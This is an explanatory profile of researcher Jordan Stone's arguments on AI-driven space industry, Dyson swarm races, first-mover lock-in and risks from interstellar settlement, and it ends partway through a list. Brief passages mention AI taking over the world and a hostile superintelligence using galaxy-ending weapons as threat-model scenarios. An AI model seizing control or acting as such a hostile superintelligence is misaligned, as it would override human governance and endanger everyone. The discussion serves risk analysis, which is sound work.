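# Jordan Stone on advanced AI, space expansion and who governs it

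## Who is Jordan Stone, and what does he argue?

Jordan Stone is a researcher who writes about space governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that determine who may do what beyond Earth. He came to it from astrobiology, the study of how life arises and where else it might exist. He argues that advanced AI could make large-scale industry in space possible within decades, and that whoever leads that industry could permanently set humanity's course. He thinks the decisive moment, if there is one, will most likely come on Earth soon after someone builds a superintelligent machine, as writers on AI risk generally assume. But he also sees a second opening for someone to gain that lasting influence, elsewhere in the solar system, and thinks very few people are working on it.

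### From astrobiology to space governance

Stone first trained in the natural sciences. His CV lists a first-class degree in zoology from Aberystwyth University in 2020 and a master's in environmental geoscience from Newcastle in 2021. His master's research led to a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications* on how movements of the Earth's crust produce oxidants in hot environments where microbes live. He was already interested in space policy during this period. In 2020 he gave a talk at a student conference on space law that presented the terraforming of Mars as ecological restoration, and in March 2022 he joined the Space Generation Advisory Council (SGAC), an international network of students and young professionals in the space sector.

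He went on to a PhD in astrobiology at Imperial College London. While there, he began posting as JordanStone on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. His early posts include an introduction to space and existential risk from September 2023 and "An exhaustive list of cosmic threats" from December 2023, which readers rated well above anything else he wrote in that period.

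In August 2024 Stone announced an SGAC project on the long-term effects of what people do in space. He asked for volunteers with backgrounds in space policy, engineering, physics and planetary science, and for partner organisations that study space governance or s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The group grew to 17 members. His article about the project, *Future Space Generations*, describes its method, which was to imagine ways the far future in space could go badly and then work backwards to conditions today that make them likelier. His bad futures ranged from contaminated planets and a ruined Apollo landing site to weaponised asteroids and war between planets. The lack of agreement over who may claim a location in space is one item in the article's long list, but a similar worry later became the main focus of his work.

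Stone's focus had narrowed by the time he was working with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. Forethought's *Jordan Stone* page lists him as a visiting scholar working on the relationship between rapid AI progress, space governance and the long-term future. His most recent work there is with Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse. Forethought says Parrack researched AI and space expansion for the organisation. Moorhouse is a research fellow who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse* page. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) ask whether the first actor to build a strong position in space could keep everyone else out, either by occupying the best orbits and lunar sites or by shooting down rockets.

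Stone is now leaving Forethought to found a longtermist space governance organisation with Chase Hamilton, an attorney in Washington who, according to Forethought's *Chase Hamilton* page, used to advise technology companies on space law and export controls. He announced the spin-out in *JordanStone's quick takes*, his thread of short posts, at the end of a six-month research sprint on space governance. The organisation did not yet have a name, and the pair were still looking for people to help set it up. They plan research on orbital data centres (satellites that run AI computing on solar power), on military activity beyond Earth orbit, and on the use of AI to analyse space surveillance data. They also want to win over the existing space policy profession, which is the main reason for a separate body. Forethought's readers know about AI but need space explained to them, while space lawyers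 need AI explained, and many of them will also want to hear why they should care about people who might live in space centuries from now.

They are joining a tiny field. Stone reports that lists of people who work on space governance with the far future in mind contain 10 or 15 names, and he estimates that their combined effort equals about three full-time jobs.

### The ideas he starts from

Stone starts from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The far future could contain vastly more people than are alive now, particularly if humanity spreads beyond Earth, so longtermists give great weight to anything that might shape it permanently.

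Stone refuses to set out a plan for the ideal galactic civilisation, because it would require answers to questions nobody has answered, including what consciousness is and which moral theory is right. He also gives humanity only a 10 to 30 per cent chance of getting through all the hard steps. In most of the cases where it succeeds, he expects an AI that shares human aims to have done much of the thinking.

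Stone draws an alternative from two philosophers. Toby Ord proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out its moral questions before it makes irreversible choices such as settling the stars. William MacAskill coined the word viatopia for a state of civilisation well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. Mapping viatopia is one of Forethought's research aims. Both ideas let Stone put off deciding what the future should look like and ask how to keep the choice open. He proposes intermediate goals that he thinks almost any moral outlook would share: surviving, avoiding war, not wasting resources, keeping values from drifting, and preventing anyone from seizing power. He concentrates on the seizure of power because it could happen soon and could wreck all the other goals at once.

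In Stone's account, AI makes a seizure of power in space conceivable. Three terms for it recur in his writing. Transformative AI speeds up technology and the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is far more capable than people at almost all intellectual tasks. For Stone's argument, the most important product of any of these is robotics good enough for self-replicating industry, in which machines build more of themselves from local materials. A factory that only makes solar panels adds the same number every year, but if it also makes factories, capacity keeps doubling and grows about a thousandfold after ten doublings. Stone thinks machines like this could plausibly arrive without superintelligence.

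Such an industry could grow far larger in space than on Earth because far more energy is available there. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest passes the planets unused. A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun to capture some or most of its output. Stone stresses that the idea is less exotic than its name suggests, since the collectors are solar panels in orbit and need not surround the Sun. He expects a growing space economy to start building them as a normal part of business.

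The last idea is lock-in, a state in which one actor, institution or set of values becomes very hard to displace. An actor that owned most of the Sun's energy might be that hard to displace. Stone does not treat lock-in as bad in itself. He thinks some person, country, coalition or AI will eventually gain control of the long-term future, and he wants to influence who it is and how carefully they decide.

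### Three contests, one after another

Stone put these pieces together in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future*, posted on 30 November 2025. He argues that there are three occasions on which a single actor could settle humanity's long-term course.

Stone thinks the contest for Earth comes first and is already under way. An actor could win it by controlling the most powerful superintelligence, or by mastering self-replicating machines before anyone else and outgrowing every rival.

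If nobody wins Earth, the contest moves to the Solar System, where the winner is whoever comes to dominate the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm. Much later, that actor might turn to star lifting, which means removing material from the Sun to use as fuel. Stone expects that construction of a swarm could begin between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives. Elsewhere in the essay, he expects this contest to open within 5 to 20 years, which would mean between 2030 and 2045. The two ranges only partly overlap, and neither is based on a published calculation.

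If several powers end up sharing the Sun peacefully, they would then compete for the galaxy. To win, a power would have to reach most other star systems before its rivals and keep control of them.

The division into planet, star and galaxy follows the Kardashev scale, an old scheme that ranks civilisations by how much energy they command. Stone admits that the boundaries blur. The order matters more to his argument. Each contest takes place only if the one before it produced no winner. He pictures a ball rolling across a row of valleys. It may settle in the first or, if it has the momentum to roll out, in the second.

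He also tells a short story to show how the Solar System contest might be lost without anyone noticing. Transformative AI arrives in 2030 and robotics advances rapidly. The United States and its partners build bases on the Moon, and the American approach to space law prevails, so private companies may mine and sell space resources. One or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. Eventually one starts making solar panels from what it mines and uses the power to mine more. By then it has a lead of about five years, and because its capacity feeds its own growth, nobody catches up. Stone asks readers when the outcome became inevitable, which is a good question because every step before the last looks like ordinary commerce. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how fast the industry grows and what rivals do in the meantime.

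### Why the stars hardly count

Stone guesses that the contest for Earth determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the contest for the Solar System about 30 per cent. He calls the contest for the galaxy a "rounding error".

Stone defends that last figure with a thought experiment set around 2040, in which two actors both want the whole galaxy. One launches a spacecraft straight at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to build a Dyson swarm there and spread outwards. The other stays in the solar system and builds a swarm around the Sun first.

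Stone argues that the one who stays has the better plan. The traveller has no swarm to power the launch, so it would have to push the craft with lasers on the ground or in Earth orbit, or use rockets, which are so inefficient over these distances that getting the journey much below a century is extremely hard. The rival at home can also sabotage the lasers as it gains control of the Solar System. It can block the beam early, so that the craft never reaches full speed, or block the beam meant to slow the craft down, so that it shoots past its target. Meanwhile, the swarm at home grows until it can send probes to thousands of stars. Anyone who wants the galaxy should therefore want the Sun first, and the contest for the galaxy is likely to be decided within the Solar System.

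Stone says this is a minority position among the people he learned from. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imply that races to other stars matter a good deal, and Stone traces their view to work by Ord and by Anders Sandberg, who has long studied megastructures. Sandberg is also a source for the Solar System part of the model. He and Stuart Armstrong wrote a 2013 paper on taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm and then settling the galaxy, and Stone has reworked its calculations. Stone writes that most of the essay's ideas began with other people. He thanks Ord, Sandberg, Moorhouse, Parrack, James Giammona and Matt Allcock for conversations about them, and says that none of them has endorsed the result.

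The percentages are subjective guesses with no model behind them, and Stone doesn't claim otherwise. If they are the odds that somebody wins each contest, then Earth produces a winner 70 per cent of the time and the Solar System accounts for practically all of the other 30, so a contest that gets past Earth nearly always ends with someone owning the Sun. Yet Stone spends much of the essay warning about a future in which nobody wins and rival powers spread across the galaxy. Perhaps he means the figures as a measure of how much each period matters, whether or not anyone wins, since his wording allows either reading.

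Stone's 30 per cent figure is tentative. One reader suggested that growth on Earth alone might give someone an unbeatable lead, in which case the contest over the Solar System would matter little. Stone replied that he was open to that possibility and was still trying to estimate how often such a lead would arise on Earth and how often in space.

### When space governance would not matter

Since the contest for the Sun happens only if Earth has no winner, rules for space are worth much less in some futures than in others. Stone names three kinds of future in which they matter little:

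- Humanity goes extinct.
- AI takes over the world, or a benevolent superintelligence exists and everyone follows its advice.
- One person or a small group takes over the world and does not care what anyone else thinks.

He allows an exception to the last. A ruler who had taken over the world but would still listen to advice might welcome a well-made plan for the rest of the universe, and having one ready could then matter enormously.

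Stone has described on the Forum several futures in which advanced AI neither goes very wrong nor solves the problem of governing space along with all the others. He was answering the sort of objection a sceptic might raise here, that these three cases cover nearly everything. Robotics might advance quickly without AGI ever arriving. AGI might arrive unevenly, in the hands of several companies, without turning on anybody. It might serve only its owner, or several AGIs might serve owners who want incompatible things. The people in charge might not trust even a wise superintelligence, or the law might give it no role in government. In all of these futures, technology advances very fast and people still argue over who gets what. Stone's case requires only that some of them be fairly likely, not that they be the most probable outcome.

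## How fast could AI-run industry grow in space, and would the first mover win?

In the contest for the Solar System that Stone describes, a feedback loop drives industrial growth. AI automates robotics, robots mine asteroids, and factories turn the metal and rock into solar collectors, which power more mining to supply more collectors. Because each round is larger than the last, the project would look negligible for most of its duration and then outgrow everything else in its final few years. The value of a head start depends mainly on how long each doubling takes.

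### Taking Mercury apart

Stone builds on a calculation from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). The paper is about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that a civilisation like ours could send probes to other galaxies fairly easily. The launches would need an enormous power source, so they worked out how long automated machines would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm.

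Their lightest design consists mostly of thin mirrors, which focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. They made five assumptions:

- One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury provides the first power.
- The collectors deliver a third of the energy that reaches them.
- A tenth of the delivered energy throws material off the planet, and processing and waste take the rest.
- Half of the planet's material is fit for making collectors.
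- Turning material into a collector and moving it to the right orbit takes five years.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days. Stone says 99 per cent of the planet goes in the last four years, which is about right for growth at this pace. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the details hardly matter, because if the loop works at all, exponential growth completes the dismantling within a small number of cycles.

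The five years in the 2013 model are the delay between mining material and getting power from it, though Stone has called them essentially the doubling time. The paper's swarm grows from one square kilometre to about 4.2 × 10¹⁶, which takes 55 doublings. Allowing 31 years for the mining and five more to put the last collectors in place, it doubles every eight months. An industry that doubled every five years would be only about 150 times its original size after those 36 years. The faster growth is possible under the paper's assumptions because, by a rough calculation, one square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance can lift enough material in five years to make 670 more. The model is therefore much less cautious than Stone takes it to be.

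The 31 years are counted from when a fully automated mine is already working on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg did not forecast when that would happen. They claimed only that AI and self-replicating machines could plausibly arrive within the next few millennia, so any argument for an early start needs other evidence.

### Stone's dates

Stone has rebuilt the model with different inputs. He thinks nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury, so he looks at metallic and stony asteroids instead, and he has tried putting the swarm much closer to the Sun. He also accounts for refining materials and building infrastructure, which he says the original leaves out. That is only partly right, since nine-tenths of the energy in the 2013 model goes to processing and losses. He shortens the time needed to make a collector too, because five years seems far too long to him if advanced AI has transformed robotics.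 He imagines it taking days or weeks.

He concludes from this work that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. He expects construction to start between 2035 and 2060, so the swarm could be complete between 2055 and 2120.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked Stone on the Forum what justified such confidence in the range. Stone conceded that his essay did not justify it. He has kept the model private, partly because it is unfinished and partly because he worries about publicising an argument that Dyson swarms are easier to build than people think. He said readers should treat the range as the opinion of someone who has spent a fair amount of time on the subject. Kokotajlo saw no danger in publishing. Until Stone publishes the model, nobody else can check whether each of his changes lengthens or shortens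 the schedule.

The lower limit looks especially hard to defend. A rough calculation suggests that cutting the delay in the 2013 model from five years to one would shorten the whole project to about ten years, and Stone expects a delay of far less than a year. Something else must be slowing his version down, and he suggests it might be a shortage of some material, such as an ingredient of the onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters use as propellant.

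Growth is much faster in Kokotajlo's own example. A colony on Mercury starts with a mass of 10⁹ kilograms, or a million tonnes, and doubles every month. To match the planet's 10²³ kilograms, it has to grow by 14 orders of magnitude, which takes between 46 and 47 doublings, or just under four years.

He notes that this ignores heat, and heat is a serious problem for Mercury. Pulling the planet apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and with monthly doublings about half the mass would leave in the final month. That would require billions of watts per square metre of the surface. If one per cent of it turned into heat there, the ground would be hot enough to boil rock. Armstrong and Sandberg's slower schedule has a milder version of this problem, and they mention the difficulty of cooling the core. Kokotajlo suggests that builders could avoid it by using many cold asteroids instead.

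The whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than one per cent of Mercury's, although Stone says asteroids contain more than enough material for a swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's budget allows nearly four kilograms of mirror per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron. At that weight, the entire belt would make about 1.5 per cent of a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Stone's collectors, which he describes as roughly a millimetre thick, would need even more material. A full swarm made from asteroids would need either much thinner film, which Armstrong and Sandberg think likely anyway, or an orbit much nearer the Sun, where there is less area to cover.

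A small fraction of a Dyson swarm would be enough to dominate the Solar System. Stone says that 0.1 per cent of one would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. If he means the energy people use, his number is too low. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm* (2021) gives the Sun's output as 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and the world's consumption in 2019 as about 18.5 trillion watts, so 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times human consumption. Even if the collectors deliver only a third of that, as in the 2013 model, they would supply nearly 7 billion times human consumption, ten times Stone's figure.

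He also says that a swarm 0.1 per cent built is at least 80 per cent of the way to completion, and here the arithmetic supports him. Going from a thousandth to the whole takes only ten doublings. If the project needs 55 doublings in all, 45 are already complete, and 82 per cent of the time has passed.

### What a head start is worth

Stone expects the first mover to have a large advantage, partly because it is hard to see what people are doing in deep space. Thin collectors are difficult to spot from Earth, and a mining company has an innocent reason to own solar panels. Still, he gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could hide the early stages of a swarm, and even then only briefly.

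His second reason is the cost of catching up. In his model, the first mover's initial collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years and about 150-fold in five. If the leader spent $500 million to start, a rival who noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. Stone suspects that the rival might not be able to manufacture and launch that much equipment at any price. But a large state could easily afford $40 billion, since the Apollo programme cost several times as much in today's money. After eight years at the same pace, the rival would have to spend $3.2 trillion.

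Collectors near the Sun can also shade those further out. Stone fears a race to ever closer orbits, which would end only when the collectors melted or became too expensive to cool, and the builder with the best design might take everything. Heat would cause trouble well before anything melted, because the efficiency of solar cells depends strongly on temperature, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. But an inner swarm that covers one per cent of the Sun blocks only about one per cent of the light, so it can't cut off a rival's supply until it is nearly complete.

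None of this settles whether a lead would last. Suppose two rivals start with the same equipment and double at the same constant rate, but one starts later. If the lag is *L* and the doubling time is *T*, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) for as long as both keep growing at that rate.

| Doubling time | Lead from a one-year head start | Lead from a five-year head start |
|---|---|---|
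| 5 years | 1.15 times | 2 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| 1 month | 4,100 times | the swarm is finished before the rival starts |

In Stone's illustration, the first mover has about five times as much energy as the second after 36 years. At eight months per doubling, that corresponds to a head start of about a year and a half. If they divided the Sun's output in that ratio, the leader would get five-sixths and the rival one-sixth, which is still trillions of times what humanity uses now. Stone suggests that the leader could use its advantage to destroy the rival with lasers or missiles. Perhaps it could, but then force would have made the lead permanent, and its success would depend on how well each side could defend itself.

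A lead can also widen without violence if the leader grows faster than its rival. In a podcast carried by Forethought's *ForeWord* (November 2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, discussed several ways this might happen. The first mover could take scarce orbital slots, get more chances to improve its designs, and build with material not launched from Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discussed why SpaceX might give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. That might let it keep competitors from starting at all.

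Small differences in growth rate can help the follower just as much. A rival whose doubling time was 10% shorter would make up a head start of more than three and a half years by the time the swarm was complete. Latecomers often grow faster because they can copy what worked. So the first mover is secure only if it can keep rivals from getting its technology, or the materials and orbits they need.

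### Would rivals wait?

Kokotajlo agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, and he thinks it is unlikely to occur for that reason. If self-replicating industry works in space, it presumably works on Earth too, and every country that has it will race to grow. If one of them stopped growing for a year, it would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. He would rather think about total economic power than about the swarm alone.

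Stone replied that the rivals might all be growing but putting their effort in different places. A country far behind on Earth could switch to space and overtake the leader there, since Earth's whole economy could never match the output of a swarm. He thinks one country might manage this if it already had mines and factories in space, or if the others were too busy fighting for survival to invest there. It might also make a huge investment that others thought reckless, or build slowly and quietly until it was too far ahead to stop.

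These circumstances are unusual, and the leading powers would all know the case for Dyson swarms. But Kokotajlo's argument also has a weakness, because faster growth makes smaller delays matter. At his rate of one doubling a month, a rival that starts three months late is behind by a factor of eight. Even if governments and companies all hurry, they may not start within a few weeks of each other.

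### The missing technology

Another reader on the Forum doubted the premise, because most of the technology doesn't exist and small, poorly funded groups are working on separate pieces of it. The reader said that getting from today's papers on space mining to a self-replicating factory in deep space would be like getting from a medieval blacksmith to a gigafactory. A programme larger than Apollo might close the gap sooner, but nobody could run one discreetly. Even with such a programme, it would still be hard to send power across the Solar System and protect machinery from radiation.

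The point about secrecy is strong, and Stone already concedes most of it with the 20 per cent estimate. The rest depends on how much AI speeds up engineering. Engineers have ideas for starting small. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has described a plan for lunar industry that begins with simple machines unable to copy themselves fully and improves them until they can. It requires launching 41 tonnes to the Moon, or 12 tonnes for a version with industry a hundred times smaller and benefits that arrive eight years later. Clark estimated that sending that much on Starship would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. Transport alone would cost several times the $500 million in Stone's example, though governments have paid more for single space projects.

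No one has done the equivalent work for a Dyson swarm built by AI. The research group Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how good AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It wants researchers to choose a technology, state what AI can do, and estimate how long building it would take. Epoch AI could name only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. That lends some support to Stone's guess about how quickly robots could make collectors, though an industry that can reproduce itself in space needs more than solar panels.

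Forecasters also disagree about when AI could run an industry without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that he finds anything sooner than 20 years implausible. Construction would start near the beginning of Stone's window if Cotra is right, but probably not in its first decade if Lee is.

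### Does Earth decide first?

Even a working Dyson swarm might lose to an opponent on Earth. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about using a giant space laser as a weapon, Stone pointed out that tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite. A superintelligence on Earth might wreck a vast, thin structure with a single, far cheaper projectile. He expected Earth to have the advantage until the side in space became much more powerful. He has also said that if he owned a Dyson swarm run by AGI, he would be scared of a superintelligence on Earth, though not of Earth's economy. If he is right, the first mover would be easiest to stop in the early years of construction, when a head start is supposed to matter most.

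Stone has also conceded that growth on Earth might settle the contest first. A commenter he calls Tom, apparently Tom Davidson, raised this possibility with him. Davidson had written a post about how one actor could outgrow the rest of the world through super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Under those conditions the larger economy grows faster, so its lead widens. Davidson argues that an actor who started with more than half of the world's resources, and did not trade, would produce a growing share of the world's output.

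Most of the possible growth is in space, as Stone says, but Earth may have enough room to decide the winner. The sunlight that reaches the planet carries about 10,000 times the energy people use, so energy use could double about 13 times before it matched that supply, though waste heat would make Earth unlivable sooner. Reaching the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings from today's level. Tom's argument needs only the first dozen or so to produce a winner, who could then expand into space without hurry or forbid anyone else to try. The demanding assumption in his argument is that one country starts with half of the world's resources, which none has today.

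Stone accepts that the danger he describes in space is much like the one in Tom's post, but he sees ways space might still make a difference. Someone might block others from reaching it, or claim resources there and defend them. Someone might also start the industrial boom in space early and pull ahead once growth on Earth slowed.

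## Why does Stone think settling other stars could end badly?

If nobody wins the contest for Earth or the Sun, several rival powers will be free to settle other stars. Stone is about 90 per cent confident that unchecked competition between them would be a moral catastrophe. He expects them to waste resources on war or on preparing for it. He thinks at least a few of the billions of independent settlements would do something horrific, such as using all of a star's energy to run digital minds in torment. He also claims that each new settlement raises the chance of a disaster that destroys all of them.

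He set out that claim in June 2025 in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a Forum post he also published on LessWrong.

### When could anyone leave?

Stone thinks a mission to settle another star could depart before superintelligence exists. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that a superintelligence would be in charge long before there was any interstellar civilisation. Stone agreed, but said the important date is when the first mission able to spread by itself departs, because the rest of the expansion may then be inevitable. Transformative AI would presumably come before superintelligence, and he thinks it could speed up engineering enough to make such a mission possible.

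Others, including Ajeya Cotra, would put the two events in the opposite order, with superhuman AI first. Cotra expects near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts inventing things. Epoch AI gives the self-replicating interstellar probe as an example of a technology whose difficulty someone should work out.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a much longer wait. The median Stone cited in June 2025 was 2248, with a quarter of the probability before 2116 and a quarter after 2500. His source was apparently the question *When will a crewed spacecraft enter interstellar space for the first time?*, where 142 forecasters have given a median of 2244. Because the question is about crewed spacecraft, the forecast is weak evidence about robotic probes, which could go much earlier. Propulsion researcher Marc Millis calculated that nobody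 would have the energy to launch a probe to Alpha Centauri before about 2463, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight in the News* (2012). But he assumed that energy use, and the share of it devoted to spaceflight, would follow past trends, and self-replicating industry would break both trends.

The nonprofit Fermi Explorer plans to launch a symbolic mission towards Alpha Centauri in 2029, according to Starlust's *80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri 4.4 light-years away*. The journey would take so long that there is no need to worry about the craft arriving first. Stone concedes that even a real settlement mission launched in the next couple of decades would be slow enough for later ships to overtake.

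The same slowness is part of his case for seizing the Sun before heading for Alpha Centauri. He cites a proposed antimatter mission that would take about 40 years to go a third of the way. Suppose the traveller takes 100 years, while a rival at home spends 60 years, the longest time in Stone's range, building a full Dyson swarm. If the swarm then launches a probe at half the speed of light, the probe arrives nine years later, about 30 years ahead of the traveller.

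Arriving first might not be enough to keep the star, either. Stone guesses that a newcomer would need about 20 years to build a basic swarm, and that until then fights between spacecraft would favour the attacker. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the race to other stars more seriously, and they would have the stronger case if a small colony could hold its star against everyone who came later. Stone doesn't claim to know how much of a lead the colony would need to do that.

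### Dangers that distance does not stop

People often recommend settling space as a form of insurance, since a colony on Mars would survive an asteroid strike on Earth. Stone accepts this for local dangers. Even a supernova affects only the nearest stars. His worry is what he calls galactic existential risks, which are events that could destroy the long-term potential of a civilisation of any size. He lists ten, and for each he guesses how likely it is to be possible at all and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if somebody set it off. Three of them do most of the work:

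- Self-replicating machines could spread from star to star and attack any sign of technology. Stone took this idea from the science fiction writer Charlie Stross. He is certain such machines are possible and gives them a 75 per cent chance of ending a galactic civilisation.
- Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest-energy state. A violent enough event might tip a small region into a lower one, creating a bubble that expands at the speed of light and tears apart all matter in its path. Stone gives this a 50 per cent chance of being possible and a 100 per cent chance of being fatal.
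- A hostile superintelligence could use any of the other weapons, perhaps with no interest in its own survival. He is certain that one could exist and 80 per cent confident that it could end a galactic civilisation.

Stone thinks the person most likely to cause such a disaster would be someone trying to end suffering on an astronomical scale. An experiment that went wrong could also cause one.

### A small risk, a billion times over

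Stone argues mostly in words and with a graph, but the mathematics is simple. If each of *n* star systems has an independent probability *p* of starting a catastrophe that nobody survives, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In Stone's example, humanity settles a billion star systems, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster. The chance that everyone survives is then 0.999999 raised to the power of a billion, which is roughly e^−1000, or one in 10⁴³⁴. His argument works with far fewer systems. At the same risk per system, the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent at about 693,000 systems and 99 per cent at 4.6 million.

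Toby Ord replied on the day of the post with a model that also includes the insurance. He assumed each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. If any planet survives, its people can resettle the others.

| Planets | All destroy themselves in the same century | One destroys everyone | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
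| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | about 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | about 0.0007% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

The safest number of settlements is six with the inputs Ord chose, which were arbitrary. Different inputs would change that number, but the risk would still fall at first and then rise. He said he had not previously noticed that some of the danger grows with the number of settlements even if they all cooperate.

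Both calculations assume that each settlement's risk is independent of the others'. Forum commenter Michael St Jules suspected that Stone was treating the events as more independent than they are. If the vacuum is stable, *p* is zero for everyone, and adding settlements adds no risk from vacuum decay. So if there is a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is impossible, the total risk from it can never exceed 50 per cent. Stone answered that a civilisation would need a coin that always lands heads, and he did not see how it could tell that coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999 per cent of the time.

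Settlements might also behave alike. If the same careful AI ran every star system, they would probably all refrain from the fatal experiment, or all attempt it. Ord thinks the risk depends on how many systems are governed independently. Doubling the population of a well-run system needn't double its risk, because under a good government the system's safety doesn't depend on its most reckless citizen.

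The other assumption is that the risk never falls. If the total risk in century *t* is *p*ₜ, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₜ). As long as no single century is certain to be fatal, that product is above zero whenever the sum of the risks is finite. A risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every century adds up to 2 per cent, which leaves a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. If the risk falls more slowly, from 1 per cent to a half of 1 per cent, then a third, then a quarter, the sum is infinite and disaster is eventually certain. But disaster would take about 10³⁰ centuries to become more likely than not, long after the last stars have burned out.

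Expansion means that risk has to fall much faster. If the number of settlements doubles every century, the risk at each one has to fall to a quarter of its previous level each century to halve the total. Ord thinks humanity might get its risk down to 1 per cent per century without great difficulty. For a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems to have the same total risk, each system's risk would have to be one in ten trillion per century, and he is unsure that anyone could achieve that.

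### Does physics allow it?

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, objected to Stone's estimate of 50 per cent for vacuum decay. Stone had based it on a survey of physicists, and Finnveden pointed out that the figure was the probability that decay is possible in principle, not that anyone could cause it. The survey appears to be the one in *Vacuum Decay*, where 20 experts gave an average probability of 46 per cent that the vacuum can decay. Their answers fell into three groups, at 10 per cent or less, at 50 per cent, and at 70 per cent or more. Those who thought decay possible generally expected that triggering it would be a serious challenge even for a civilisation with a galaxy's resources.

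Stone replied that advanced enough technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Finnveden countered that those laws can permit a state that nobody has the means to reach. For example, physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

*Destroying the universe* makes a more cautious case for concern that doesn't depend on Stone's premise. The paper considers it very unlikely that anyone could trigger decay with the resources of the Solar System, but it still advises against letting everyone settle space as they please, because if decay can be triggered, any sufficiently advanced civilisation could do it alone.

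A commenter called Sharmake thought most of the other dangers were either defensible or dependent on shaky physics, and suggested that Stone's title should have referred only to "unacknowledged tail risks". Stone said he could dismiss any single item, but that together they convinced him at least one or two were real. The combined risk depends on probabilities he more or less made up. He gives four of the most speculative dangers (particle decay, time travel, altered constants and collisions with other universes) a 10 per cent chance each of being possible. If they are independent, there is about a 31 per cent chance that at least one is both real and fatal. He says a conservative figure would be 1 per cent each, which lowers the total to 3.5 per cent.

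### War between stars

The threat from machines and superintelligence depends on whether attackers can beat defenders. In June 2025 Stone thought attackers eventually would. He argued that countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy one within an hour. He knew this was a minority view and invited readers to change his mind. Finnveden replied that an attacker has to focus a lot of energy on a tiny, distant spot, so a defender can escape by moving unpredictably.

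By November Stone had changed his mind and thought defenders had the advantage. In *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future* he estimated that a defender could hold off another star's entire Dyson swarm with a swarm one fifth the size, and perhaps one twentieth. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. The defender also has energy and materials close at hand for repairs. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago. It waits at least another century for its weapons to arrive and a century more to learn whether they worked, and then it still has to occupy the system.

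This weakens two of the three main dangers but doesn't remove them. Stone's ratio applies to two sides of equal size, so an attacker with more than five star systems might still overwhelm a defender with one. Stone still worries that self-replicating machines could reach that size by spreading through uninhabited systems first. The third danger, vacuum decay, is no smaller, because a debris cloud wouldn't stop it.

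Strong defences would also protect cruel settlements, as Avi Parrack pointed out in a comment on the June post. If one settlement tortured its inhabitants, the others could send a fleet and still fail to stop it. For the same reason, it would be very hard to impose rules on settlers who had left without any. If Stone's revised view is right, extinction by war is less likely, but the terms on which settlers leave matter more.

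Stone's overall confidence has varied. He said that "probably" in his title meant just over 50 per cent. In November he was about 60 per cent sure that the risks were real and, if settlements became independent of one another, inevitable. He put the Forum's view at about 25 per cent, presumably based on a poll its staff had attached to the post. By February 2026 his own figure ranged from 20 to 70 per cent "depending on the day". He says he is more worried than his readers mainly because most of the dangers may still be undiscovered, which may be true, although nobody can write rules against specific dangers that haven't been identified.

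### A government for the galaxy

Stone's June post sets six requirements for a system of government that could prevent these disasters:

1. It spreads ahead of human settlement, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
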